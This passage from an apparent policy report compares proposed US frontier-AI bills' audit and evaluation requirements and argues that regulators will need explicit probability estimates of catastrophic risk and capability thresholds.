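| FRONTIER Act, July version | Ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size | Independent auditors |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Evaluation and government approval before a model's release | Independent organisations |
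| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Tests against government standards before a company uses a model internally or releases it | Government staff inside the companies |

These accounts describe tests, audits and standards but no requirement to state a probability. But the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous, and the Secretary would need some idea of how much risk is acceptable in order to use that power consistently. Even with a result like 12 break-ins out of 12, someone would still have to estimate how likely the model is to cause serious harm after release, and how much a ban would reduce that chance if similar models were already available.

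The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues point out that neither the Act's original impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines explain how to calculate it. American drafters could be more specific by requiring each assessment to state the event, the period, a range of probabilities and the strength of the evidence. A standard form might help, such as the AI Risk Report Card proposed in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, but nobody has yet tested whether the card helps the people who receive it.

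The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Regulators would need a measure of capability, and would face the same problems as anyone setting a trigger. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in that time. Regulators would therefore be wise to revisit any threshold Congress had in mind when it passed the law.

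None of the bills is close to passing. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats control.

There is already some demand for AI risk estimates. The White House has given leading developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws. Incident reports describe past events, so officials who receive them will still need someone to estimate what the reports imply about the year ahead.
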